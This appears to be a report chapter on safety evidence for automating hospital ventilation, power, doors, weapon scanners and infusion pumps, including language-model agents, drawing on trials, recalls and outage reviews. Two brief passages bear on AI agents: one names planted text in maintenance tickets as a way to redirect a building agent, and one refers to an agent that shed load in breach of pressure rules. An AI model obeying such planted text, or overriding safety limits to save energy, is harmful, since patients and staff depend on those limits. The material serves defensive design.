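Software is easier to test on a real building than on a patient. An engineer can let a new program run a cooling plant for a month and go back to the old settings if the rooms get too warm. But testing is harder in hospitals than in offices, because the air in some hospital rooms is part of the treatment.

### Rooms that depend on their airflow

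People in an operating room shed particles that carry bacteria, so the ventilation supplies filtered air and pushes it out towards the corridor. An isolation room for tuberculosis draws air in instead. Patients with very weak immune systems need outward flow to keep out spores of moulds such as *Aspergillus*, which can cause severe lung infections. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, these spores fall only about a metre an hour in still air, and air currents can keep them airborne indefinitely.

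The table gives minimum rates from CDC's *Guidelines for Environmental Infection Control in Health-Care Facilities* (2003), which reprinted them from a 2001 building guideline. One air change is a volume of air equal to that of the room. Later US standards raised the minimum for operating rooms to 20.

| Room | Direction of airflow | Air changes per hour | Of which outdoor air |
|---|---|---|---|
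| Operating room | Out | 15 | 3 |
| Protective room for patients with weak immunity | Out | 12 | 2 |
| Isolation room for airborne infection | In | 12 | 2 |
| Intensive care | Not specified | 6 | 2 |
| Ordinary patient room | Not specified | 6 | 2 |

A very small pressure difference maintains the direction of airflow. The minimum for operating and protective rooms is 2.5 pascals, the pressure under a quarter of a millimetre of water. A building agent that reads only temperatures would not detect the loss of this pressure difference.

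The guideline lets a hospital reduce the air changes in an unoccupied room if the full rate returns whenever someone uses the room and the air keeps flowing in the same direction. Load shedding must not upset the pressure balance or the minimum rates, a rule the agent in the earlier example broke. The guideline also rejects rooms that can switch between inward and outward flow to serve both kinds of patient, so an agent should have no command that reverses a room's airflow.

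### An empty room may still be contaminated

If air in a room mixes perfectly and nothing adds to the contamination, its concentration falls as:

C(t) = C₀e^(−Nt)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration, *N* is the number of air changes per hour and *t* is the time in hours. When 99% has been removed, C(t)/C₀ is 0.01, so *t* = ln(100)/*N*, or about 4.6/*N* hours. That is 14 minutes at 20 air changes an hour, 23 minutes at 12 and 46 minutes at 6.

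Suppose a patient with tuberculosis leaves an isolation room at noon for a scan. The room has 12 air changes an hour, so the ward lets a cleaner in after 23 minutes, when 1% of the contamination should remain. But a building agent detects that the room is empty as soon as the patient leaves, and cuts the ventilation to 3 air changes an hour to save energy. After 23 minutes, e^(−3 × 23/60), or 32%, of the contamination remains. The cleaner breathes air with about thirty times the expected contamination, and the room would need 92 minutes to reach 1%.

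The occupancy sensor in this example worked properly. The mistake was reducing the ventilation as soon as the patient left. A local controller could prevent this by keeping ventilation at the full rate for at least 23 minutes after the last person leaves, which would use little extra energy.

A motion sensor can also miss a sleeping patient, and the system may then cut ventilation from 12 air changes an hour to 3. If the patient releases particles at a steady rate, their concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to *N*. If the level at 12 air changes is 1, it climbs towards 4 at 3 air changes and reaches 3.3 after half an hour. When a nurse walks in, the sensor detects her and the fans speed up, but the level is still 1.3 ten minutes later. She gets most of her extra exposure after the fans have sped up.

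CDC warns that air rarely mixes perfectly in real rooms, so removing airborne particles takes longer where air stagnates. It adds that patients with tuberculosis probably do not release particles at a constant rate. A hospital should treat the calculated removal times as minimums.

In operating theatres, the concern is how quickly they can return to use. NHS England's *Generating energy efficiency savings through controlling theatre ventilation* (2026) urges hospitals to slow or stop the ventilation in unused theatres. After a long switch-off, a theatre with ultra-clean ventilation needs about 25 minutes of airflow before it is safe, and a conventional one needs about 30. According to the bulletin, staff will probably take longer than that to fetch an emergency patient and prepare the instruments.

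The ventilation has to start when a surgeon decides to operate, and an agent that waited for an occupancy sensor to detect the team would start it too late. NHS England therefore wants a panel in each theatre that clearly shows the ventilation status. The temperature should stay between 16 and 25°C while the theatre is off, and the theatre must not draw in air from neighbouring rooms.

### Power within ten seconds

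When the mains supply fails, US standards require a hospital's emergency generators to take over the circuits for exit lighting, alarms and essential patient care within ten seconds. An automatic transfer switch detects the loss of voltage, signals the generator to start, waits until its supply is stable and moves the circuits to it.

Larger equipment can follow in stages, because the surge of current that motors draw when they start could overload the generator. In the US this delayed group can include the fans for isolation and operating rooms, so airflow may stop for a while even when the generator works as intended. Ten seconds is also too long for some devices. Infusion pumps normally have batteries, but a network switch without one will restart, and the alarms that pass through it may take minutes to return.

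A language-model agent has no useful role in the first ten seconds of a power failure, because it may take longer than that to reply and the network it needs may be down. The transfer switch should work without the agent, and the agent should have no command that can disable the generator or disconnect essential circuits.

An agent could help later, for instance by recommending which offices should lose cooling if fuel runs low. No known published trial has let a learned controller manage a hospital's switch to generator power, and savings measured on an ordinary day do not show how the controller would behave during an outage.

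### Automatic energy control in working hospitals

Most field trials of advanced building control use model predictive control, in which the controller predicts temperatures and energy use over the next few hours or days from a model of the building. It picks the cheapest plan that stays within set limits, carries out the first step, then takes new measurements and plans again. Engineers can base the model on the building's physics or fit it to past data. A controller whose model is fitted to data is called a learned controller.

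The trial closest to patients took place in the surgery centre of a Brazilian hospital. *Experimental Data-Driven Model Predictive Control of a Hospital HVAC System* (2021) describes a controller that learned how two operating rooms and a waiting room responded to cooling. It used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. The controller ran continuously for four days while the centre was in use.

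The researchers kept the fans at constant speed so that the controller could change how cold the air was without reducing the air changes. This was sensible for a first test, but the trial therefore provides no evidence about software that adjusts airflow or pressure. On a hot day the temperature went above the 21°C limit, and at one point a chilled-water pump stopped. The best energy saving, 4.76%, came from a simulation, and a four-day trial is too short to separate the controller's effect from changes in the weather and the surgical schedule.

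An Italian trial lasted much longer but was further removed from patient care. *Demonstrating a smart controller in a hospital integrated energy system* (Gambarotta, Malabarba and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller for the plant that supplies heating, cooling, electricity and steam to the roughly 900-bed Sant'Anna Hospital near Ferrara. One part of the controller plans the whole year, because the plant earns incentives that depend on its annual efficiency. Another part calculates every 15 minutes which units should run and at what output.

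The way the researchers introduced it could serve as a model for other hospitals:

1. They tested the controller on a detailed computer model of the plant.
2. They installed meters and recorded how the plant performed under its old settings.
3. They ran the controller in shadow mode, on live data but without sending its commands.
4. They connected it to the building management system, which received its targets and continued to operate the equipment.

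The team also added safeguards in case the new program had problems, and reports that these safeguards worked. The old building management system stayed in place, so the hospital could fall back on it.

The simulation predicted that the controller would cut operating costs by 10% and electricity purchases by 27%, while using 9.9% more fuel. The two years of field data, which include the period before the change, also showed lower electricity purchases and a better financial margin. But changes in weather, energy prices or the number of patients could have contributed to those differences. The trial tested the supply of heat and power to the building, and software that saves energy there may not be safe for controlling the air in a particular room.

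Hospitals can save energy with much simpler automation. Since 20 January 2025, Nuffield Health's hospital in York has shut down its theatre ventilation from 22:00 to 06:00 every night and all day on Sundays, according to Nuffield Health's *Greener theatres*. The ventilation is off for 72 hours a week, or 43% of the time. A control panel at the nurses' station and remote checks help staff see whether the system is following the schedule. Staff do not have to trust a prediction, but a fixed schedule cannot account in advance for an emergency operation at midnight.

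Cleveland Clinic's *Lower air turnover in unoccupied ORs shows safety and savings potential* describes a study of whether reducing air turnover in empty operating rooms leads to more wound complications. Wound complications are a better measure of safety than room temperature, but studying them requires many patients. If 2% of wounds normally became infected, researchers would need about 3,800 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%.

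The large national savings are also mostly modelled. NHS England's bulletin estimates savings of 132 to 286 megawatt-hours per theatre each year, and more than £43 million in total. The total is the saving from one conventional theatre multiplied by about 3,300. This assumes that every theatre now runs at full power day and night and recovers no heat from its exhaust air. Theatres that already have a night schedule or heat recovery would often save less.

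### Why small trials can exaggerate savings

Field trials are rare even outside hospitals. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) counts 106 papers with field tests among nearly 2,900 on these two methods, less than 4%. Only 16 of the 106 tested reinforcement learning.

The savings in individual trials can be large but uncertain. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods in an occupied house for a month each. Predictive control saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%) and reinforcement learning saved 20.9% (2.6% to 38.3%). With intervals this wide, the trial does not show which method was better.

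*Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) describes a 31-day office trial in which predictive control cut the energy use of four rooftop units by an estimated 40%. One of the researchers said that such savings depend more on how bad the previous control was than on how good the new one is. A hospital with badly set equipment might therefore get much of the benefit by correcting the settings. In the trial, a separate watchdog program checked each command before it reached the equipment, much like the hard limits on an infusion pump.

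A trial in only a few rooms can report savings that do not exist. If software lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the rooms next door, which then need more heating. In a simulated example by Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, software controls a quarter of a small building for five cold days:

| | Old control | New control | Change |
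|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled room | $10.17 | $8.34 | −$1.83 |
| Rest of the building | $30.49 | $31.70 | +$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | −$0.62 |

Anyone who metered only the controlled room would report a saving of 18%, when the building saved 1.5%. If energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building, the size of the error depends on how easily heat passes through the walls:

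false saving ÷ true saving = heat flow to neighbouring rooms ÷ heat flow to outdoors

In this example the two heat flows are 90 and 45 watts per degree of temperature difference, so the false saving is twice the true one and the room appears to save three times as much as the building does. For a room with no outside wall, the entire saving is false.

Heat passing between rooms can distort estimates of energy savings, particularly in hospitals, where operating rooms often have no outside walls and a cautious trial would start with only a few rooms. Running fans more slowly and heating less outdoor air still saves energy, which researchers can measure by metering the whole air-handling system. Of the 80 commercial field papers that Khabbazi and Kircher considered, only 34 tested control of a whole building, and none of the others explicitly corrected for heat from neighbouring rooms.

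### Language models in building control

There is even less field evidence for language-model agents. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use in a working building. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. The reviewers judged that no system was ready for industry to adopt.

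The best field evidence comes from a project called Office-in-the-Loop. Its language model chose temperature settings for a real office using a heat map, sensor readings and comments from office workers. The project ran for two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks and reported energy savings of 47.9% when the language model worked alone. Two of the four pilot papers describe this same experiment, so they do not count as independent confirmation.

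An office trial of this kind can show that a language model can interpret a complaint such as "it's freezing by the window" and change a setting. It provides little evidence about isolation rooms, where people would not feel a loss of pressure and so would not complain about it.

Slowness is one reason to keep such a model away from direct control. The agents that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed took seconds to minutes per decision, while some control loops need an answer within about a second. An agent that set only a room's target temperature, as suggested earlier, would be fast enough.

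One system in the review also gave different recommendations when researchers repeated the same run. In another study, training raised a model's accuracy at diagnosing faults in air-handling units from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but the model needed separate training for other equipment, such as chillers. A hospital that tested an agent on one air-handling unit would learn little about how the agent would manage the rest of the plant.

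The control prototypes also had no formal layer of limits between the model's output and the equipment. Neubauer and colleagues recommend software that enforces such limits, separate watchdog sensors and a fixed controller as a fallback. In an isolation room, the limits on the fan controller described earlier could also include a minimum of 12 air changes an hour.

The text a building agent reads is a further weakness. It may include manuals, work orders and messages from staff, and few designs check where it came from. A line in a maintenance ticket could change what the agent does, whether an attacker planted it or a contractor wrote it about another building.

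The uses that the reviewers consider most suitable for early trials keep a person in charge. They include helping staff search equipment manuals, training technicians, explaining what a predictive controller recommends, and cleaning up the names of sensors and equipment. The names need cleaning up because hospital records are often poor. Richard Vedvik, an engineer interviewed for Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Automation, controls leading concerns for hospital engineers and designers*, says that when a hospital replaces part of its control system, the old software often keeps entries for devices that are no longer there. Staff may then have to check two systems to find out what is happening.

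An agent would inherit those errors. John Bowling, another engineer in the same article, hears "a lot of marketing around AI" in building automation. For now, he allows for AI in his designs only by keeping the names consistent.

### What vendors claim

Companies that sell building software report more success in hospitals than researchers do. R-Zero, which adjusts ventilation to match occupancy, claims a 30% cut in heating, cooling and ventilation energy at a children's hospital system, compared with a pre-project baseline. It puts the saving at 23,000 kilowatt-hours in a building of 521,000 square feet (about 48,000 square metres).

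Those figures imply that the equipment used only about 77,000 kilowatt-hours before the change. According to the figures behind NHS England's bulletin, one conventional operating theatre running at full power without heat recovery uses 357,000 kilowatt-hours a year. R-Zero's saving therefore probably covers a short period or a small part of the building's energy use. The 30% may be correct for what the company measured, but a hospital should not apply it to an annual energy bill.

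Johnson Controls' *Smarter HVAC control for your operating room* promotes automatic setback and says that operating rooms are unused more than 70% of the time. This is plausible, since a room used from 8:00 to 18:00 on weekdays is idle for 118 hours a week, or 70%. The figure indicates the potential to save energy but does not show that the software can safely detect when a room is idle.

Schneider Electric has tested AI room controllers in occupied buildings, according to Facilities Dive. One site in Montreal had 67 of them in offices, conference rooms, a cafeteria and other spaces. The company names a major hospital in Saudi Arabia as an early customer, but neither that sale nor good performance in a cafeteria shows that the controllers can protect an isolation room.

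A hospital could ask any of these vendors for whole-building meter readings over at least a year, a list of the rooms the software did not control, and a log of every staff override. For rooms with pressure requirements, the most useful record would be the number of minutes the pressure was outside the limits, with and without the software.

### Doors that must open and doors that must stay locked

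When the power fails, a fail-safe lock opens but a fail-secure lock stays locked, usually only from one side. A drug room can therefore have a fail-secure lock that keeps people out but lets a pharmacist inside leave by turning the handle.

The table shows typical arrangements. The details depend on local fire rules.

| Door | If power fails | If there is a fire | During a lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
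| Public exit | Opens from inside | Opens from inside | Keeps people out, still opens from inside |
| Maternity ward exit | Unlocks | Unlocks | Locked, but staff can open it |
| Secure psychiatric ward | May stay locked | Staff unlock it if patients must move | Locked |
| Drug room | Locked from the corridor | Locked from the corridor | Locked from the corridor |
| Fire door across a corridor | Closes without locking | Closes without locking | Depends on the hospital's plan |

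Hospitals cannot simply empty the building in a fire, because many patients cannot walk and some depend on machines. Staff usually move patients through a fire door into the next section of the same floor, so a door that locks by mistake could trap both patients and staff.

Locking exits to protect infants conflicts with the need to leave quickly in a fire. Babies on many maternity wards wear electronic tags, and the exits lock or sound an alarm if a tag comes near without authorisation. The US Life Safety Code, a widely adopted fire standard, allows hospitals to lock these exits only if staff can open them at any time and the locks release when they lose power or when the smoke detectors or sprinklers operate. At some exits, pushing the bar instead sets off an alarm, and the door opens after 15 seconds, or at once in a fire.

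Someone trying to abduct a baby could therefore set off a fire alarm to release the doors. Hospitals usually address this by sending staff to guard the exits whenever the alarm sounds. A lockdown during a shooting creates a similar conflict, because a fire alarm may release the doors keeping the attacker out.

The fire alarm should cut the power to the locks through a direct connection that no software can block, rather than leaving an agent to settle such conflicts. An agent could check the cameras for smoke, but if it wrongly decided that an alarm was false and relocked a ward, people could die. An agent might still show guards the nearest camera or recommend which door to watch.

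A door controller can lose its network connection while it still has power. Many controllers then go on working from a stored list of valid badges, but a door that depends on a central agent for each decision cannot. The stored list is a better fallback, though the door may still open for someone whose badge the hospital cancelled an hour earlier.

### Independent evidence on security systems

*Intelligent Hospitals*, a 2024 trade article by King, lists access control and surveillance among the usual features of a smart hospital. According to HealthTech, building systems can also work with fire systems to help keep evacuation routes safe. Neither source gives test results, and the Johnson Controls survey mentioned earlier shows only how common AI security systems are.

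Weapon scanners have received the most independent scrutiny. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which makes AI-based scanners, of misrepresenting how well they detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. Evolv settled and agreed not to make unsupported claims. The case focused on schools, though hospitals use the same kind of scanner.

New York City tested Evolv scanners in its subway for 30 days in 2024. In 2,749 scans, they found 12 knives and no guns and raised 118 false alarms, about 4% of scans and nine in ten alarms. The news site Hell Gate reported that roughly 85% of alarms were false in an earlier trial at Jacobi Medical Center, a public hospital in the Bronx.

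These results do not show how many weapons the scanners missed. To measure that, testers have to carry a known set of weapons through them, including small knives and weapons hidden beside other metal objects.

A simple calculation explains why false alarms are so common. Let *p* be the share of people who carry a weapon, *s* the share of weapons that the scanner detects, and *f* the share of unarmed people who set it off. The chance that an alarm is correct is:

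*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In this example, 5,000 people enter a hospital each day and five of them have a weapon. The figures are invented.

| | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons detected | 90% | 70% |
| Unarmed people who set off an alarm | 5% | 1% |
| Correct alarms per day | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| False alarms per day | 250 | 50 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 1.8% | 6.5% |
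| Weapons missed per day | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The sensitive setting finds one more weapon a day and causes 200 more searches. If each search takes a minute, guards spend more than four hours a day searching people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital that has had a shooting may accept this.

Letting an agent act on the alarms itself would be much less acceptable. If it locked the entrance for two minutes after each alarm, the entrance would be closed for about eight and a half hours a day at the sensitive setting. Some of the people outside would need emergency care. A guard should check an alarm before the hospital locks anything, unless there is other strong evidence of an attack.

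Video analysis has the same base-rate problem. A program that monitors 200 cameras for fights and raises one false alarm per camera per day will produce 200 false alarms a day, while most of those cameras will not record a fight all year. No widely cited independent hospital trial has measured both missed events and false alarms for such software, or shown that it reduces injuries to staff.

Evidence is also missing for agents that control hospital doors. A useful first test would run the agent in shadow mode, as in the Italian study of an energy controller. Security staff would then compare the log of its lock commands with what the guards did. Nurses and resuscitation teams would also need to review the log, because they know which doors they need to get through quickly, and when. The hospital would still need supervised drills to see how people behave when a door actually locks in front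 of them.

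## Failure reports from hospital devices, buildings and AI agents

People watch for failures during trials and drills, but failures in ordinary use become known through manufacturers' recalls, adverse-event reports to regulators about harm or near misses, and hospitals' accident investigations. These records can prove that a failure is possible, and they often explain how it happened.

Failure reports cannot show how often a failure happens. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports about pump A and 10 about pump B. If hospitals own 100,000 of A and 5,000 of B, then B has five times as many reports per pump. Even this comparison is wrong if B's users are more willing to report problems than A's.

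The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, received 56,000 reports about infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009. *Ambulatory chemotherapy* attributes them to mechanical, software or programming errors. In one example, a pump registers 10 millilitres an hour as 100. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* gives the same total but describes the reports more broadly, as incidents related to intravenous infusions. It counts 710 deaths among them, but only 14 cases in which using the pump directly caused death or serious harm. Many patients on pumps are very ill and may die for other reasons. Neither source gives the number of infusions, so nobody can calculate a rate from these reports either.

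### Seventy serious pump recalls

US hospitals often keep using recalled infusion pumps, following a warning until the manufacturer supplies a correction. The FDA puts a recall in Class I, the most serious class, if the fault could foreseeably cause serious harm or death. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) classified the faults in 70 Class I recalls from 2001 to 2017, some of which involved more than one fault.

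| Fault | Recalls |
|---|---|
| Component failure, such as a broken door or faulty sensor | 22 |
| Software failure | 17 |
| Alarm failure | 15 |
| Power failure | 9 |
| Flow too fast | 3 |
| Backflow or uncontrolled flow | 3 |
| Unexpected shutdown | 2 |
| Wrong label | 2 |
| Short circuit, undetected air in the line, weak sterile seal, leaking cartridge | 1 each |

In ten of the alarm failures, the alarm did not sound, and five were false alarms. A false alarm can also harm the patient, because some pumps stop delivering the drug when an alarm sounds.

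Of the 66 recalls that described the main harm to patients, 36 involved underdoses and 18 overdoses. A maximum rate in the drug library cannot prevent an underdose, so for a patient on norepinephrine, a hospital also needs a second pump within reach and a quick way to detect that the drug has stopped.

The FDA gave device design as the cause of 28 recalls and use error as the cause of only one. Recalls provide little evidence about the errors that SHERPA looks for, because a company issues a recall when its product needs correcting, and a nurse who types the wrong rate into a working pump does not usually trigger one. The human factors review reports that use errors cause a high percentage of serious drug events with pumps.

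The counts also depend on who classifies the recalls. Gao and colleagues found software failures in 17 recalls, but the FDA named software design as the cause of only six. In *FDA Infusion Pump Recalls* (2026), the consultant Chen counts 189 Class I recalls across a wide range of pump types. This total is not directly comparable with the 70, so the difference is not evidence that pumps have become more dangerous.

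Gao and colleagues warn that the FDA never hears about many defects because hospitals report them only to the supplier. Four companies accounted for 57% of the recalls, but that may be because they sold more pumps.

### When the correction causes the next fault

Recent recalls, including a series involving Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pump, show how hard it is to keep a pump's safeguards working after it goes on sale. In February 2026, FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* notice warned that the Ivenix pump could overestimate its remaining battery power and shut down without the usual low-battery alarms. The screen could also freeze if a nurse entered a rate such as 0010 that exceeded the drug library's limits. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA Class I recall* reports two serious injuries linked to these software faults.

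The company told hospitals to install version 5.10.2, then check the batteries and replace any with a health reading of 70% or less. But according to FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* notice, the new version could show a false battery health of about 69% and set off an alarm that shuts the pump down within five minutes unless someone plugs it in. Staff who followed the earlier advice might have replaced a good battery. The company had no reports of serious injuries from this second fault by the end of April 2026.

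Reading the pump's data more carefully would not have helped an agent solve this problem, because the data were wrong. Someone had to plug in the pump or bring another one. Pump alarms generally depend on a person nearby. Existing systems do not routinely send alarms to staff elsewhere, according to *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*. A pump without power also cannot hold the last safe rate.

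Other recalls concern dose alerts. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) covers 13,613 pumps that, because of a software design change, may start an infusion without warning the nurse that the dose breaks a soft limit. A year earlier, the same manufacturer found that another model could bypass its maximum-dose alert, according to RecallCheck's *ICU Medical Plum Duo*. Until a software update is ready, nurses programming an extra dose on the Plum Solo have to look for a small icon beside the dose. An agent sending a dose over a data link would need another way to detect the problem.

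A pump's software may not detect some faults in the tubing. BD found that some infusion sets for its Alaris pump deliver fluid much less accurately than it had claimed, mostly at rates below 1 millilitre an hour or with extra doses of up to 5 millilitres. At the dilution used earlier, a 3 kg baby receiving norepinephrine at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute needs only 0.56 millilitres an hour.

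BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths from this problem by 19 August 2026. But *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026) also says that users may not recognise the tubing as the cause of a change in the patient's condition, and a nurse who does not suspect the tubing will not report it. Cardinal Health had packed the same sets into its own kits, according to *FDA Early Alert* (2026), so a hospital could have the faulty tubing without buying it from BD.

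Among these recent recalls, Baxter's Novum IQ pump has the most reported injuries. If staff do not load the tubing properly, the pump may deliver the drug faster or slower than its setting. In 2025, FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* notice listed 79 serious injuries and two deaths associated with this problem. The reports do not establish that the pump caused each injury, but they are enough to justify checking the patient's response as well as the pump's log.

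Physical damage can also produce commands that nobody intended. When an Ivenix pump is dropped, a cable may come loose and cause the screen to register random touches, even if the pump looks undamaged. FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* notice on this fault reports two serious injuries. An agent might mistake such a touch for a nurse's decision to change the infusion rate.

### Why Sedasys disappeared

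Sedasys is a rare example of an automatic drug-delivery system that reached the US market and then left it. It gave propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or a similar examination. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* describes how the system monitored blood pressure, blood oxygen, breathing and heart rhythm, and checked whether the patient responded to sounds. Sedasys was meant to let a doctor and nurse sedate patients without an anaesthetist controlling the drug.

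The FDA rejected Sedasys, a computer-assisted system for propofol sedation, in 2010, although the agency's outside advisers had recommended approval, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. The FDA approved it in 2013, but only for healthy patients having routine procedures with an anaesthesia professional immediately available.

*Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* reports that, in a randomized trial, 5.8% of patients sedated with Sedasys had adverse events, compared with 8.7% of those given conventional sedation. A measure combining the depth and length of falls in blood oxygen was about a quarter as high with Sedasys. But the machine could not give deep sedation or help a patient with a blocked airway, so it still needed capable people nearby.

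Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary Ethicon made the machine, stopped selling it in March 2016. A spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on other devices, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* links the decision to a wider restructuring, while MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) attributes it to poor sales and resistance from doctors and nurses. NCSES's *Case study*, a US government summary, identifies lack of demand as the root cause. It mentions opposition from the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the small number of procedures for which hospitals could use the machine.

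Sedasys had been subject to a Class I recall in May 2015. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, which reproduces FDA data, records that disinfecting methods outside the instructions had damaged the plastic of the control unit. The available evidence therefore suggests that Sedasys was withdrawn for commercial reasons and not because it injured patients. Because it was used only briefly, there is also little experience of how it would have performed in sicker patients or over many years.

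### Two data centres and one hot day

Pumps and monitors increasingly depend on shared computer systems, which can fail across a whole hospital at once. On 19 July 2022, London reached 40°C and two data centres failed at Guy's and St Thomas', a National Health Service trust that runs several hospitals. The centres supported 371 IT systems, including patient records and electronic prescribing. Each centre was the other's backup, but they were less than two miles apart, so the same heat affected both.

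According to a review by Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), the air-conditioning units at Guy's started shutting down soon after noon, and by 14:16 the room, normally about 20°C, had reached 50.3°C. The cooling at St Thomas' did not fail completely, and the temperature there peaked at 36.2°C. This was within the equipment's permitted range, but the data storage still failed. The likely cause, according to the review, was a combination of ageing equipment, heat and dry air.

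The storage at St Thomas' had groups of 20 to 22 disks, and each group could survive the loss of two. Heat can defeat this kind of protection by making every disk more likely to fail. As an invented example, suppose a group has 21 disks and each has a 1% chance of failing that day. If they fail independently, the chance of losing three or more, and therefore the group, is about 0.1%. If heat raises each disk's chance of failure tenfold, to 10%, the chance of losing the group rises about 300 times, to 35%.

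Several other safeguards failed. The temperature-monitoring software for St Thomas' ran on the storage that was failing, so staff lost access to it at 13:28. Email alerts stopped about 50 minutes later. Some instructions for restoring the systems were on a damaged server. The staff intranet, which the trust would have used to explain what was happening, was also down.

Staff had planned to cool the condensers at St Thomas' with a hose, but a broken connector delayed them. They had no such plan for Guy's because its data centre had coped with earlier heatwaves, and on the day they struggled to find a water supply on the roof. The trust had listed overheating at St Thomas' as a risk in 2018, then closed the entry in 2020 and merged it with others. Its auditors later checked the main risk registers of several other NHS organisations, and none listed extreme heat or the loss of air conditioning.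 A hazard analysis that took its list of risks from another hospital would probably have missed overheating.

In the two weeks when the main patient systems were down, the trust received 64% of its usual July referrals, carried out 68% of its usual diagnostic tests and made 71% of planned surgical admissions. Outpatient appointments fell less, to 84%. Staff worked on paper and often had to rely on patients and relatives for medical histories.

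The trust found little harm compared with the disruption. By the end of September, staff had linked 166 of 5,726 incident reports to the failure. They classed 145 as causing no harm, 20 as low harm and one as moderate harm. In the moderate case, surgeons had to cancel a pancreas transplant because they could not get blood results quickly enough to monitor the patient safely. The patient later had a successful transplant, but nobody could use the first pancreas.

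These figures may be too low, because staff filed fewer reports than usual during the outage and the harm review was still open when the trust published its findings. Besides incident reports, the trust examined deaths, complaints and unplanned admissions to intensive care. It found no connection between the outage and two deaths that a medical examiner had flagged.

The low level of harm depended on people still being able to give care without the computers. If agents had been setting infusion rates from those data centres, nurses would also have had to take over many infusions while already working on paper.

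### Why a second copy may add little

The heat at the two data centres was a common cause, like the network cabinet in the earlier load-shedding example. Engineers can estimate its importance with a simple model. Let *q* be the chance that one safeguard fails, and let *β* be the share of those failures that would also disable its backup. The chance that both fail is then approximately:

*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

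Suppose *q* is 1% and *β* is 10%. Both safeguards fail about once in 930 times, compared with once in 10,000 if they were independent. Adding a third identical safeguard with the same weakness improves this only to about once in 1,000. Keeping two safeguards but reducing *β* to 5% improves it to about once in 1,700. These figures are illustrative, but the first term usually dominates, so making the backup different is often better than adding another copy.

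For a data centre, a different backup might be in another city. For a pump, it might be a built-in controller that needs no network, with an alarm on the pump itself. Hospitals should be particularly careful about using one language model to check another, because the judges in Ghafouri's tests tended to miss the same errors.

### One faulty update, hundreds of hospitals

Failures at separate hospitals can also have a common cause. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software for protecting Windows computers, and the computers that installed it crashed. Staff had to repair each computer by hand because the crashed computers could no longer receive a correction over the internet.

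In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on US hospitals by repeatedly checking which of their internet services responded. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly connected with patient care, including fetal monitoring, heart monitoring and access to scans. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff schedules and security cameras. In the part of the study that scanned hospital networks, 58% of outages ended within six hours and 8% lasted longer than two days.

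This method measures how far the problem spread, but not what happened to patients. Tully and colleagues could not tell whether a ward had a working backup or identify the purpose of many services. They also included only organisations that use Epic's health records. Some outages that day may have had other causes, but in one set of checks there were 128 outages on the day of the update, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks.

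The software that failed was meant to protect the computers. A central program that enforced limits on every hospital agent could create the same kind of risk, because one bad update could stop all the agents or remove the limits from all of them. Hospitals can reduce this risk by updating a few devices first and waiting before they update the rest, and by keeping some limits inside the pumps and fan controllers. If the update closes a security gap, waiting leaves the remaining devices exposed for longer.

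### Attacks and their effects on patients

An attacker can deliberately create a common cause of failure. In January 2025, the FDA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned about a patient monitor that the Chinese company Contec made and other firms also sold under their own names. The monitor could send patient data to an outside address, and an outsider might be able to control it or make it malfunction. The FDA knew of no injuries at the time. The security firm Claroty later argued that the problem was probably careless design rather than a deliberate back door, but a hospital has to guard against the same effects in either case.

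The FDA advised hospitals to disconnect the monitor from the network and use only its local functions. A nurse could still read it at the bedside, but a controller that received the patient's blood pressure over the network would lose its signal. A hospital that relied on such a controller for automatic infusions would have to change how it treated the patient to follow this advice.

Ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until someone pays, has affected many more hospitals. The WannaCry attack of 2017 led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments in the UK, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. That review puts the number of hospitals affected at 50, while *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* puts it above 80.

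The second study looked at two San Diego emergency departments whose own computers were working during a month-long cyberattack on a neighbouring hospital group in 2021. Their ambulance arrivals rose by about 35%, the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the share of patients who left without seeing a doctor rose from 2.6% to 5.1%. A hospital that depends on agents may therefore need a fallback that can cope with a neighbour's patients as well as its own.

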